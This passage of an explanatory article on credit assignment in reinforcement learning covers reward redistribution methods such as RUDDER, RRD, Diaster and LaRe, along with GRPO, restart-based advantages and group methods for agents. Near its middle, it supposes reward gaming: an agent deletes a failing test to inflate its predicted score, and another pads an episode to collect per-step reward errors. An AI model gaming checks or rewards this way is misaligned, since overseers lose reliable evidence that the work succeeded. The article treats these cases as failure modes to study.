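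*Preference Transformer* (2023) moves further from a plain sum. It gives each step an importance weight and a reward that can depend on the history, then adds up the weighted rewards. Trained on real human preferences, it identified critical events and produced rewards good enough to train agents on navigation and robot-arm tasks. But a model this flexible can also fit people who simply add up step rewards, so its success doesn't prove that people judge episodes differently. Asking people to rate episodes with swapped beginnings and endings, as in the password example, would be a more direct test.

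## How do reward redistribution methods spread one score over the steps?

Most standard reinforcement learning algorithms work better with a reward after every step than with one number at the end. *Reward redistribution* replaces the episode score G with inferred step rewards that add up to G, exactly or approximately. These rewards only have to lead the agent to the same best policy as G would, preferably sooner, so they can differ from any step rewards the overseer had in mind.

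### Why the best policy stays the same

Suppose the payments $\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_H$ add up to G(τ) in every possible episode τ. A policy π produces τ with some probability $P_\pi(\tau)$, which doesn't depend on the rewards. The expected total of the payments is then

$$\hat J(\pi)=\sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat r_t(\tau)=\sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau)=J(\pi).$$

In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) call two problems *return-equivalent* if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected total reward in both. The best policy in one is therefore also the best in the other. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) extends this result to agents that see only part of the state.

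The proof doesn't assume that the score is a sum of fixed step rewards, because each redistributed reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, if the reviewer gives 1 for a fix without a leaked password and 0 otherwise, the agent could start with a reward of 0.5 and lose it if it leaks the password. The fix would then earn another 0.5 if the password hasn't leaked and nothing if it has, and a run with neither a fix nor a leak would lose 0.5 at the end. These rewards reproduce the score in all four cases. But the same fix, applied to the same files, now earns different amounts, and an algorithm that expects one average reward per state and action will treat the difference as noise.

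Return equivalence also doesn't determine how quickly the agent learns. Assigning −1,000 to the first step and G + 1,000 to the last is return-equivalent, and so is leaving the whole score at the end. The choice among return-equivalent redistributions affects only learning speed.

Some methods define the step rewards so that they always add up to the episode's score. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), which trains conversation agents, assigns each turn a *potential*, a number for how promising the conversation looks. Each turn earns the change in potential, and the last turn also earns the outcome. Since the potential is 0 before the first turn and after the last, the changes sum to 0 and the total equals the outcome, even if the potential is badly chosen. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) also keeps the total fixed while moving reward back to earlier events that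 help explain the outcome.

Discounting complicates redistribution because moving a reward changes how much it counts. If a learner multiplies rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay, a reward of 1 at step 100 counts as 0.37 at step 1. Moving it to step 1 makes it count 2.7 times as much, which can change the best policy. *Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service* (2026), which applies redistribution to a power-grid task, therefore requires the redistributed rewards in each segment, after discounting, to sum to the segment's original discounted reward. Every policy then keeps its discounted value. Under this condition, a reward of 1 moved ten steps earlier has to shrink to 0.90.

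When the per-step rewards add up only approximately to the score, the harm depends on which episodes contain the errors. If the sum misses the score by at most ε in every episode, each policy's value is off by at most ε, so the policy that looks best is at most 2ε worse than the true best. With ε = 0.03, policies worth 0.60 and 0.55 could appear to be worth 0.57 and 0.58. But training usually makes the error small only on average, over recorded episodes. If every per-step reward is 0.01 too high, the error is harmless when all episodes have 100 steps, because every total rises by 1. But if the agent decides when to submit its patch, it can gain an extra 0.5 by tidying comments for 50 more steps.

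### RUDDER: paying for changes in the forecast

RUDDER stands for return decomposition for delayed rewards. It trains a neural network on finished episodes to predict the final score after every step, and then pays each step the change in the prediction. If $g_t$ is the prediction after step t and $g_0=0$, the payment is

$$\hat r_t=g_t-g_{t-1}.$$

Here is a five-step episode that ends with a score of 1:

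| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Payment | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

A software agent might find the faulty line at step 3, break something else at step 4 and repair it at step 5. The payments add up to the last prediction, which is 1.0. If the last prediction had been 0.9, RUDDER would have paid the missing 0.1 as an extra reward after the end. This correction keeps the sum exact however bad the predictions are. (The potentials for conversations would give the same five payments if they matched the first four predictions.)

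The aim is to make the *expected future reward* zero. Suppose 0.2 is the correct forecast after step 2. Two in ten such episodes will then succeed and earn another 0.8, while the other eight will fail and lose 0.2, so the later payments average 0. The agent can therefore judge an action by its immediate payment without estimating what comes later. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and their co-authors prove that this works for a given policy exactly when the average payment equals the difference between successive action values:

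$$\mathbb E[\hat r_t]=Q(s_t,a_t)-Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

The second term depends on how the agent reached the state, but on average it is the same for every action available there, so it doesn't affect which action looks best. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies the same condition to segments of a language model's reasoning.

The usual ways of estimating action values work poorly when the score comes long after the action. Temporal-difference learning updates the value of each step from the estimate for the next one, so information about the final score moves back gradually. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates it needs to correct its bias can grow exponentially with the delay. Monte Carlo estimates average complete scores instead, so they include noise from everything that happens after the action. The same paper gives the example of a watch repairer who wants to know whether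 repairing a certain brand is profitable. Delivery costs come later and depend partly on the weather. A model that detects bad weather can attribute those costs to the weather, which makes the estimate for the brand less noisy.

Ideal redistribution requires the action values that the agent is trying to learn, but an approximation can be learned by training a model to predict the scores of finished episodes, which is ordinary supervised learning. Even a rough prediction that captures the biggest changes in expected score moves most of the reward to the right steps.

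The predictor can cause reward to go to the wrong steps in two ways. First, if later states record what the agent did earlier, the network can predict the result from the final state alone, and the action that caused it gets no reward. To prevent this, RUDDER feeds the network the differences between successive states. Second, the prediction can vary when nothing has changed. If each prediction has an independent error of about 0.05, a step that raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points gets a negative reward about 39 per cent of the time. RUDDER uses an LSTM partly because its memory stays the same until something important happens, so the errors in successive predictions tend to cancel.

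RUDDER did best on tasks designed around delayed rewards. In one, an agent on a 31 × 31 grid could defuse a bomb, which earned 1,000 points at the end with a probability of one half, but each step away from the bomb earned a small reward immediately. In another, only the first two of 20 moves mattered. The right pair lost 50 points at once and earned 150 at the end, while any other pair earned 50 at once. In medians over 100 trials, RUDDER reached 90 per cent of the best possible result sooner than all the alternatives, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

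The results on 52 Atari video games were more modest. RUDDER learned faster than PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, in 32 games and slower in 20. Its final score was higher in 29 games and lower in 23. If the methods were equally good and the games independent, a final split at least this favourable to RUDDER would occur about a quarter of the time. The gains were considerable in four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. In one of these, Bowling, RUDDER moved reward to the actions that steer the ball. The researchers expect little benefit when rewards aren't delayed, because training the LSTM takes extra time.

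### Fitting payments directly to the scores

The least-squares method that Efroni and colleagues analysed also works with a neural network in place of a list of step rewards. The network predicts a reward $\hat r_\theta(s,a)$ for each state–action pair, and training minimises the average squared difference between an episode's score and the sum of its predicted rewards.

IRCR, a simpler rule that Gangwani and colleagues proposed in 2020, needs no network. It spreads each episode's score evenly over the steps, then gives each state–action pair the average of its shares across all past episodes that contain it. The even shares in an episode add up to its score, but the averages usually don't.

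Suppose a software agent can apply a quick patch, which scores 0.6, or begin with a rewrite. A rewrite scores 1 if the agent then updates the code that depends on it, and 0 if it submits without doing so. In the recorded episodes, the agent skipped the update after nine out of ten rewrites. The table shows the rewards each method assigns to the two steps of each episode. For least squares, it shows the smallest rewards that fit all the scores.

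| Episode | Score | RUDDER | Least squares | Averaged even shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, submit | 0.6 | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Rewrite, update | 1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.05, 0.5 |
| Rewrite, submit | 0 | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.33, −0.33 | 0.05, 0 |

In the last column, the best episode adds up to only 0.55, so an agent that maximises total payment prefers the patch. The average score of episodes that contain an action is the U-function again. It ranks the actions in one state correctly for the current policy, but its sum along an episode need not rank whole episodes correctly. The agent will correct this mistake if it keeps trying rewrites. After a rewrite, updating still ranks above submitting, so the average score of rewrites will rise, and the agent will prefer them once it exceeds 0.2.

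Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, found a method between least squares and even shares. They wanted to avoid running the network on all 1,000 steps of an episode for each score. Their method, RRD, picks a random set I of K steps, adds up their payments and scales the result to the full length T:

$$\frac TK\sum_{t\in I}\hat r_\theta(s_t,a_t).$$

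On average this equals the predicted total, but it varies with the choice of steps, and squaring the error turns that variation into a penalty. The loss becomes the least-squares loss plus the average of

$$\frac{T^2}{K}\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r),$$

where Var is the variance of the payments within an episode. So the estimate of the total is unbiased, while the fitted payments have a bias towards being equal. With K = T the penalty disappears, leaving plain least squares. With K = 1, the best fit is the averaged even share. For T = 1,000 and K = 64, which Ren and colleagues used by default, the penalty is about 1.5 per cent as strong as with K = 1. The random estimate is still rough: if payments vary by about 1 within an episode, the estimated total has a standard deviation of 121.

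Ren and colleagues tested RRD on simulated robot movement tasks, with up to 1,000 steps per episode and 30 runs per task. It generally learned faster and found better policies than RUDDER, IRCR and two other methods. The bias turned out to be useful, as a version of RRD that subtracted the penalty did worse in most tasks. Larger subsets usually helped, but beyond 64 steps only HalfCheetah, a running task whose episodes never end early, showed a clear gain. Each training batch contained 256 steps, so larger subsets meant fewer episodes per batch.

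Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, split each episode in two instead. Their method, Diaster, cuts it at a random point and trains a network f, which reads steps in sequence, so that

$$f(\text{first part})+f(\text{second part})\approx G.$$

The raw reward for step t is f(first t steps) minus f(first t − 1 steps), where f is the network that predicts the episode's score. A second network then learns to predict this reward from the state and action alone, averaging over the different histories. If f fits perfectly, the averaged rewards add up to the score in expectation under the current policy. The resulting action values differ from the true ones by an amount that depends only on the state, so they rank the actions in each state correctly.

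More cuts are possible. With no cuts, f only learns to predict the total, and with a cut after every step, the method becomes ordinary least squares. In tests on four robot tasks with 0, 1, 5, 10, 100 or the maximum number of cuts, one or five cuts worked best. Leaving out the second network reduced performance on all four tasks.

Lin and colleagues suggest that Diaster relaxes the assumption that scores are sums of step rewards, since f can be any function of a part. But the relaxation is limited, because if f fits every cut exactly, swapping the endings of two episodes that meet in the same state can't change their combined score. Such a swap can change the combined score under the verdict on leaked passwords, so Diaster can't reproduce that verdict either unless the second part shows that a leak happened.

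### Telling the model what to look at

The reward assigned to a step should depend only on what matters for the score, but a network that receives hundreds of measurements has to learn which ones matter. *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2023) learns a causal model of how the state and action produce the hidden step reward, and trains the policy on a compact version of the state. The paper proves that the hidden step rewards are identifiable under this model. The proof must rely on assumptions about the environment and the data, since totals alone can leave step rewards undetermined.

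The reward a step deserves can also depend on other steps. For example, opening a file may deserve a reward only if the agent later edits it. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, consider scores that cover either a whole episode or a part of it, which they call a bag. Their transformer, a network that can relate any step to any other, reads each bag in both directions, so a step's reward can depend on what happened afterwards. They report that this consistently outperformed existing methods. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and their co-authors had decided against rewards that use later information, because such rewards can vary a lot and may no longer be a function of the current state and action.

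*Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LaRe, a method in which a language model chooses the factors used to estimate each step's reward. The model gets a description of the task and of the numbers that make up the state. It then writes five programs that each turn a state and an action into a few factors, such as the height of a robot's torso, and combines the programs into one. If the combined program fails on random test states, the model gets the error message and tries again. Least squares then fits rewards to the factors instead of the raw state. This improves the regret bound of Efroni and colleagues, because the number of distinct factor values replaces the number of state–action pairs. The improvement assumes that the factors include everything the true reward depends on.

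In a task where a humanoid robot has to stand up, the programs reduced 376 measurements to between five and six factors on average. The measurements had an average correlation of 0.20 with the true reward, compared with 0.49 for the factors. In HalfCheetah, the rewards LaRe assigned to steps differed from the true step rewards by 0.7 on average, compared with 9.6 for plain least squares and 10.7 for the version of RRD without the penalty. A small error on individual steps is better evidence of correct credit than an accurate total would be.

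Agents trained with LaRe did about as well as agents that received the true step rewards, and sometimes better. But LaRe used a task description, which the other redistribution methods lacked. For the humanoid, this description included the goal and an instruction to avoid excessive torque, which the true reward penalises. To rule out that the language model was just remembering well-known tasks, Qu and colleagues invented a new one in which three agents have to form the largest possible triangle while avoiding obstacles. LaRe beat the other redistribution methods there too, though it still had the advantage of a good description.

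Fitting the per-step rewards to episode scores also partly protects against the language model's mistakes. In a published program for the humanoid, one factor meant to measure whether the torso is upright gives the same value when the torso is upside down. Least squares can give such a factor little weight and use height instead. Agents did worse when the language model wrote the whole reward function without this fitting step.

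### What the robot tests leave out

Most of these experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator that computes a reward after every step. The researchers gave the agent only the total of those rewards for each episode. The scores were therefore noiseless sums of step rewards, which is what least squares assumes. A running robot's reward also depends mainly on its current speed, so a single step gives the network most of the information it needs to predict that reward.

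RUDDER did poorly in robot tasks, finishing behind Diaster in all seven that Lin and colleagues tried, over five runs each. This may be partly because its predictor relies on a few decisive events, which suits a task like defusing a bomb better than one where a robot earns a little at every step. Ren and colleagues explain RUDDER's poor performance differently. They say that predicting long-term totals is hard to optimise and requires fresh episodes from the current policy. Diaster also learned faster than RRD and IRCR in most of the seven tasks, but fell slightly behind both when the humanoid had to stand up. Each new method's designers ran these comparisons themselves.

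Qu and colleagues also tested LaRe on three maps of the strategy game StarCraft. It beat the other redistribution methods, although on one map all of them fell well short of training on true step rewards. In another test, they replaced the total reward in HalfCheetah with a single yes or no for whether the robot had travelled more than 500 units. LaRe again did best, even though it models the score as a sum of step rewards and a yes-or-no score isn't such a sum. A robot that covers more ground at each step is more likely to pass, so rewarding each step for distance still encourages the right behavior. A harder test would be a score that a single step can decide, such as when a reviewer rejects an otherwise good episode for one leaked password.

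### How payments mislead an agent

With only one score for every 1,000 steps, a flexible network can divide the reward among the steps in many ways that reproduce the recorded scores, and Ren and colleagues warn that some of them give the policy little useful guidance. Each method adds its own assumption: RRD is biased toward similar rewards across steps, LaRe allows only a few factors, and Zhang et al. look for causal structure. An assumption helps if it fits the task, so spreading reward evenly makes sense for a runner but not for a proof that depends on one idea.

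Credit can also go to the wrong one of two correlated steps. In an example by Qu and colleagues, an agent has to find a hidden button that opens a door, and a light switch that has no effect on the door is easier to reach. Suppose half of the recorded episodes come from an old policy that turns on the light 10 per cent of the time and opens the door 20 per cent of the time. The other half come from a newer policy, for which the figures are 90 and 60 per cent. Under either policy, the light makes no difference. In the combined records, though, the door opens in 56 per cent of episodes with the light on and 24 per cent with it off. A predictor that doesn't know which policy is acting starts at 0.40 and moves to 0.56 or 0.24. Under the newer policy, the average payments are:

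| Choice | Payment for the choice | Later payments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | +0.16 | +0.04 | 0.20 |
| Light off | −0.16 | +0.36 | 0.20 |

Because the redistributed rewards add up exactly to the episode's score, a learner that counts the later rewards finds no difference between the two choices. A learner that uses RUDDER's shortcut of looking only at the immediate reward will turn on the light every time. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and their co-authors describe a variant that estimates the expected later rewards and adds them back, which would fix this but bring back some of the noise that the shortcut avoids. Training the predictor only on recent episodes would also help, but it leaves older data unused. Least squares has less trouble if the records contain enough episodes in which only one of the two events happened. If the light and the door nearly always go together, least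 squares can't separate them either, and a penalty on large rewards will split the credit between them.

As the agent improves, it does things that were not in the predictor's training data. Suppose the patch was good in every recorded episode with a clean test run. If the agent now deletes a failing test, the predicted score may jump from 0.2 to 0.8, giving the deletion a reward of 0.6. When the grader rejects the patch, RUDDER's final correction subtracts 0.8, so the episode's rewards still add up to 0. RRD, Diaster and LaRe train the policy on the fitted rewards without such a correction, so the deletion keeps its reward until the network has learned from the new score. All three collect new episodes and refit as they go, and RUDDER trains more often on episodes whose scores it predicted badly.

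Refitting corrects step rewards that are too high, because they attract the agent and so produce new evidence. If a step reward is too low, the agent may avoid the action and gather no new evidence about it. The earlier example of fitting the rewards first had the same problem, which the algorithms with regret guarantees avoid by allowing for uncertainty about the rewards. RRD, Diaster and LaRe leave exploration to the algorithm that trains the policy, which takes random actions regardless of which step rewards are uncertain. RUDDER has its own exploration phase, but it avoids low action values, which can be a sign that the agent is stuck, and doesn't seek out uncertain step rewards either.

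## How does one outcome reward train a language model or an agent?

Language models usually learn from outcome rewards without redistributing them. The most common methods apply the single reward for an answer equally to every token in it.

### One multiplier for every token

A language model writes an answer $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ to a task x one token at a time. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the only reward is a 1 at the end if a verifier accepts the answer, so the expected reward J is the chance of passing. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, goes through the gradient of such a reward. If θ stands for the model's weights and R(y) for the verdict,

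$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb E\Big[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

The second step uses two facts: the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, and the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Each term in the sum is the change in the weights that would make one token more likely, and R(y) multiplies all of them. Counting only the rewards that come after a token would change nothing here, because the only reward comes after all of them. (In an agent's episode, the output of tools also affects the probability, but it doesn't depend on θ and drops out of the gradient.)

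### GRPO: comparing answers to the same task

With R(y) as the multiplier, failed answers would have no effect and every successful one would get the same push, however easy the task. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead samples G answers to each task and compares them. As He, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, describe it, the advantage of every token in answer i is

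$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\text{sd}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer i, and $\bar r$ and $\text{sd}(r)$ are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

If two of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in the two successful answers gets +1.73, and every token in the six failed ones gets −0.58. The group mean serves as the baseline. Dividing by the standard deviation gives unusual results more weight, so a single success among eight gets +2.65, while each success gets +1 when half of the answers pass. GRPO also limits how much an update gains from changing the probability of any one token.

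Golubev and colleagues drop groups whose attempts all earn the same reward, since every advantage in them is zero. Such groups can be common. If the model passes a task 5 per cent of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability $0.95^8$, or 66 per cent, and the model learns nothing from them. Using groups of 64 would reduce that probability to 4 per cent but require eight times as much sampling.

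Giving every token the same advantage works because errors cancel over many groups. Suppose an agent tidies comments in four of its eight attempts, and this has no effect on the result. Tidying gets an advantage of 0 on average, but in a single group the average over those four attempts is typically off by about 0.4. An action that raises the chance of a pass from 40 to 60 per cent gets an average advantage of only about +0.2, which is too small to distinguish from that error in one group. Averaged over 100 groups, the error falls to about 0.04, well below the useful action's +0.2.

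Longer episodes contain more tokens that get such random pushes. Jang points out that the variance of the gradient summed over T tokens consists of T variances and T(T − 1)/2 covariances between pairs of tokens. If the covariances are negligible, going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens multiplies the variance by about 10. In the worst case the factor is about 100, and the learner would need 100 times as many episodes per update to get back to the same noise. Jang had earlier attributed this growth to treating each token as a separate action, but corrected himself and said that it depends only on the length of the answer.

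### What a verdict can tell

If the chance of a pass is p, one verdict contains at most

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit when p is one half, and less when the result is easier to guess in advance.

| Chance of a pass | Information per verdict | All 8 answers get the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 92% |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 66% |
| 20% | 0.72 bits | 17% |
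| 50% | 1 bit | 0.8% |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 66% |

Multiplying a verdict by a gradient with billions of entries changes billions of weights, but adds no information about which answers are right.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord compares this with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. He estimates that each token offers about 3 bits for most of pretraining. A reasoning model that writes over 10,000 tokens before it is scored gets less than 1 bit for all of them. For agents on long tasks, he assumes about a million tokens per episode, so pretraining would offer millions of times more information per token. Ord calls these figures upper bounds. A model may learn much less than a token offers, partial credit could carry more than one bit, and much internet text is of little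 use. He still expects the difference to matter in practice, mainly by making the gains from reinforcement learning narrower than those from pretraining.

LoRA leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a number called the rank. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* considers a training run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which provides at most 320,000 bits. For a model with 8 billion weights, the smallest add-on, at rank 1, has 3 million parameters. That should be plenty, and the add-on learned as well as full training. A student project by Gernitis, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, tested whether richer feedback requires a higher rank. Rank 1 was again enough, whether a smaller model got one reward per answer, one per step or a signal for every token. The success of tiny add-ons is therefore probably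 weak evidence of how many bits the model absorbed.

A more direct objection is that reinforcement learning works too well for the bit count to matter much. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that labels itself speculative, notes that strong gains can appear after as few as ten updates. Training a model to imitate its own successful answers provides a signal for every token but works less well. The post's explanation is that the reward concerns exactly what the trainer wants, while most of the bits in next-token prediction concern incidental wording. That seems right about the objective, but calling the single bit "all signal", as the post does, is too generous because a lucky guess is also rewarded. The post concedes in a footnote that the signal may be very noisy.

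A small calculation helps reconcile the two positions. If a model already uses a good approach in 5 per cent of its answers, picking out that approach takes $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits. Picking out an approach it uses once in a million answers takes only 20 bits, but the model needs about a million attempts to produce it once. One bit per episode is therefore enough to select among things the model already does, but far too little to teach it a language from nothing. The blog post also acknowledges that reinforcement learning succeeds only on models that earlier training has made strong.

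### Restarting from the middle

The learner can get more verdicts about a particular step by going back to it. It keeps the text up to that step, lets the model finish the answer n times, and averages the results:

$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}R(\text{continuation } j),\qquad \hat A_t=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t).$$

The value after a step is also the action value Q of that step, because adding a step to a text produces exactly one new text. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, used such averages to label steps automatically and trained a reward model on the labels. VinePPO restarts the current model during training and uses the differences directly as advantages.

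For a 20-step answer, sampling eight continuations after every step but the last requires generating about as much text as 76 complete answers. The estimates are still rough. If the chance of a pass is near one half, the difference between two averages of eight has a standard error of 0.25, so a step that raises the chance by 0.2 has an effect too small to distinguish from noise in any single answer.

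*ProbePO* (2026) restarts from only a few points. It picks them without looking at the reward, estimates the value there, and shifts GRPO's advantage up in some segments and down in others:

$$A_{i,t}=A_i+c_{i,t},\qquad \sum_t c_{i,t}=0.$$

The average over an answer's tokens therefore stays at the GRPO value, and with no restarts the method is plain GRPO. Across three models and six benchmarks, the method consistently beat GRPO, and it stayed ahead when both had the same training time. It was also more accurate than VinePPO on all six benchmarks with 76 per cent less training time, which suggests that measuring only a few steps was the better use of the budget there.

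### Why advantages are safe rewards and Q-values are not

A learner can use these estimates as step rewards and maximise their sum, but the result depends heavily on which estimate it uses. In an example by Jia and colleagues, an agent chooses plan B or plan C and then finishes the work carefully or carelessly. Under plan B, a careful finish is worth 1 and a careless one 0. Under plan C, they are worth 2/3 and 1/2. The policy that produces the continuations picks plan B and always finishes carelessly.

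| Episode | True result | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| C, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Judged by the sum of Q-values, plan C is better, and the agent loses a third of a point. The Q-value of plan C already includes the 1/2 that a careless finish would earn, and the second step then counts the whole result again. An advantage includes only the change, so nothing counts twice. In general, if μ is the policy that writes the continuations, every policy π satisfies

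$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi)=J(\pi)-J(\mu).$$

Here $J_{A^\mu}(\pi)$ is the expected sum of μ's advantages when π acts. The two totals differ by a constant, as in the loss estimates of Ito and colleagues, so the best policy is the same for both, even if μ is poor. Jia and colleagues cite Math-Shepherd as an example of the Q-value approach. Q-values still rank the actions in any one state correctly for μ, but adding them up across states causes problems.

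A valid reward can still be useless if μ never completes an unfinished answer into one that passes, because all its advantages are then zero until the last step and the learner again gets only one reward at the end. Estimated advantages must also be accurate in the states the new policy visits, so the guarantee by Jia and colleagues includes the coverage factor again.

### Step rewards from two sets of probabilities

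Yuan and colleagues found a way in 2024 to get a reward for every token without restarts or step labels. They take two language models, a fixed reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a trainable copy $\pi_\phi$, and define the reward of an answer as

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

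where β is a constant. They train $\pi_\phi$ so that σ(r(y)), with σ the sigmoid, predicts the verdict. Each term of the sum then serves as the reward of one token. A token that is twice as likely under the trained copy as under the reference earns 0.69β, and one that is half as likely loses that much.

These *implicit process rewards* are a relative of RUDDER's payments. The probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1, and it follows that the rewards up to token t sum to

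$$\beta\log\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\,\big|\,y_{\le t}\big].$$

This is a forecast of the answer's final reward if the reference model finished it, and each token's reward is the resulting change in the forecast. The forecast is optimistic when β is small. With β = 0.05, a partial answer with a 10 per cent chance of ending with a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 otherwise, gets a forecast of 0.88. The token rewards then depend more on whether success is still possible than on how likely it is. The verdicts constrain only the total reward for each answer, so the split between tokens depends on how the network generalises.

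The extra compute goes into running and training the second model on existing answers. PRIME, a 2025 method by Cui and colleagues, keeps training this model on the verdicts for new answers so that the step rewards stay accurate as the policy changes.

Changing only how GRPO spreads the advantage takes even less compute. *GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) replaces the uniform advantage with one that varies along the answer. It computes this advantage from the token probabilities, without a value network or further sampling. On five mathematics benchmarks, it scored over 3 points higher than GRPO on average, and 4.5 points higher for the largest model, which has 7 billion weights.

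### Comparing the turns of an agent

Several attempts at the same task often pass through the same situation, for example the same page of a web shop. *Group-in-group policy optimisation* (GiGPO), by Feng and colleagues (2025), uses this to compare individual actions. It finds states that occur in more than one attempt, called *anchor states*, and groups the actions that the agent took there. In the notation of *SIRI* (2026), which trains agents with it, the advantage of an action is

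$$A(a_t^{(i)})=A^E(\tau_i)+\omega A^S(a_t^{(i)}).$$

$A^E$ is the GRPO advantage of the whole attempt. $A^S$, weighted by ω, applies the same formula to the discounted reward that each attempt in the anchor group earned from the matching state onward. As *State2State* (2026) notes, the method needs no extra rollouts per state. It only needs to search for matching states.

Suppose a shopping agent makes four attempts. From the same results page, it opens the right product in the first two and a wrong one in the other two. It then picks a size, and only the first attempt gets both the product and the size right. The table leaves out discounting. Its last two columns show the change in the average result of all attempts that reach the same state.

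| Attempt | GRPO, both turns | $A^S$, product | $A^S$, size | Change, product | Change, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: right product, right size | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| 2: right product, wrong size | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1 | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| 3 and 4: wrong product | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

All four attempts share the results page, so the step part there repeats the GRPO advantage. The step part helps with the choice of size, where it compares only the two attempts that opened the right product. But attempt 2 is still penalised for opening the right product, because it later picked the wrong size. *PTGPO* (2026) criticises state groups for mixing an action's credit with that of later decisions in this way. It instead arranges the attempts as a tree of shared beginnings and credits an action where branches with different average results separate.

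*GAGPO* (2026) starts from the averages behind the last two columns. It treats the average result of all attempts through a state as the state's value $\bar V$, and computes

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\bar V(s_{t+1})-\bar V(s_t),$$

which it then combines over later turns, where γ is the discount factor. Again this takes no value network. The method improved on strong baselines in ALFWorld (household tasks in text form) and WebShop, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights.

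Both approaches depend on states that recur exactly, and the averages in my example would be very noisy because each comes from only two or four attempts. According to *PTGPO*, decisive actions often come after the attempts have reached states that no other attempt reaches. Comparing actions from a shared state can also mislead, because one attempt may have read the customer's size before it reached the product page while another hasn't, so the same click is a good choice in the first but a guess in the second. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reduces this bias by also grouping steps by how much of their history matches, but the most closely matched groups contain fewer attempts, which makes their averages noisier.

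If every attempt through an anchor state fails, the returns are all zero and the step part of GiGPO's advantage disappears. *PGPO* (2026) calls this failure-side credit degeneracy. *Every Step Counts* (2026) objects more generally that both parts of the advantage come from the outcome and never assess the step itself. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) joins all attempts into one graph of states and credits each action for progress towards the goal, so a failed attempt can still earn credit for a useful move. The method beat earlier group-based ones on several agent benchmarks. It can't help where no attempt has reached the goal, unless something other than the outcome measures progress.

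### Better credit, or simply more samples?

A method that restarts from intermediate steps receives more outcome rewards than GRPO does, and GRPO would also improve with more of them. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the right control for this. Its method, PROVER, restarts an agent from points inside selected successful attempts. The control, Budget-Matched GRPO, uses the same number of extra runs for complete attempts and assigns credit in the usual way. Only a gain over this control is evidence that PROVER assigns credit better.

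Such controls can shrink a gain considerably. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) compares GRPO with COMPPO, a method that ties credit to the model's internal computation. Enlarging GRPO's groups from a 4 × 4 to an 8 × 8 arrangement raised its score on a fixed set of tests from 57.5 to 60.2, closing almost two-thirds of the gap to COMPPO's 61.7. On tasks like those in training, the larger groups closed only about a third of the gap, and COMPPO finished 5.2 points ahead. These proportions are rough because the larger setting had only one training run.

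GiGPO and its successors reuse the attempts that GRPO already has, so their gains can't come from more samples. ProbePO's lead at equal training time is also good evidence, because that time includes the restarts. For a method that restarts, a gain at an equal number of updates would be much weaker evidence.

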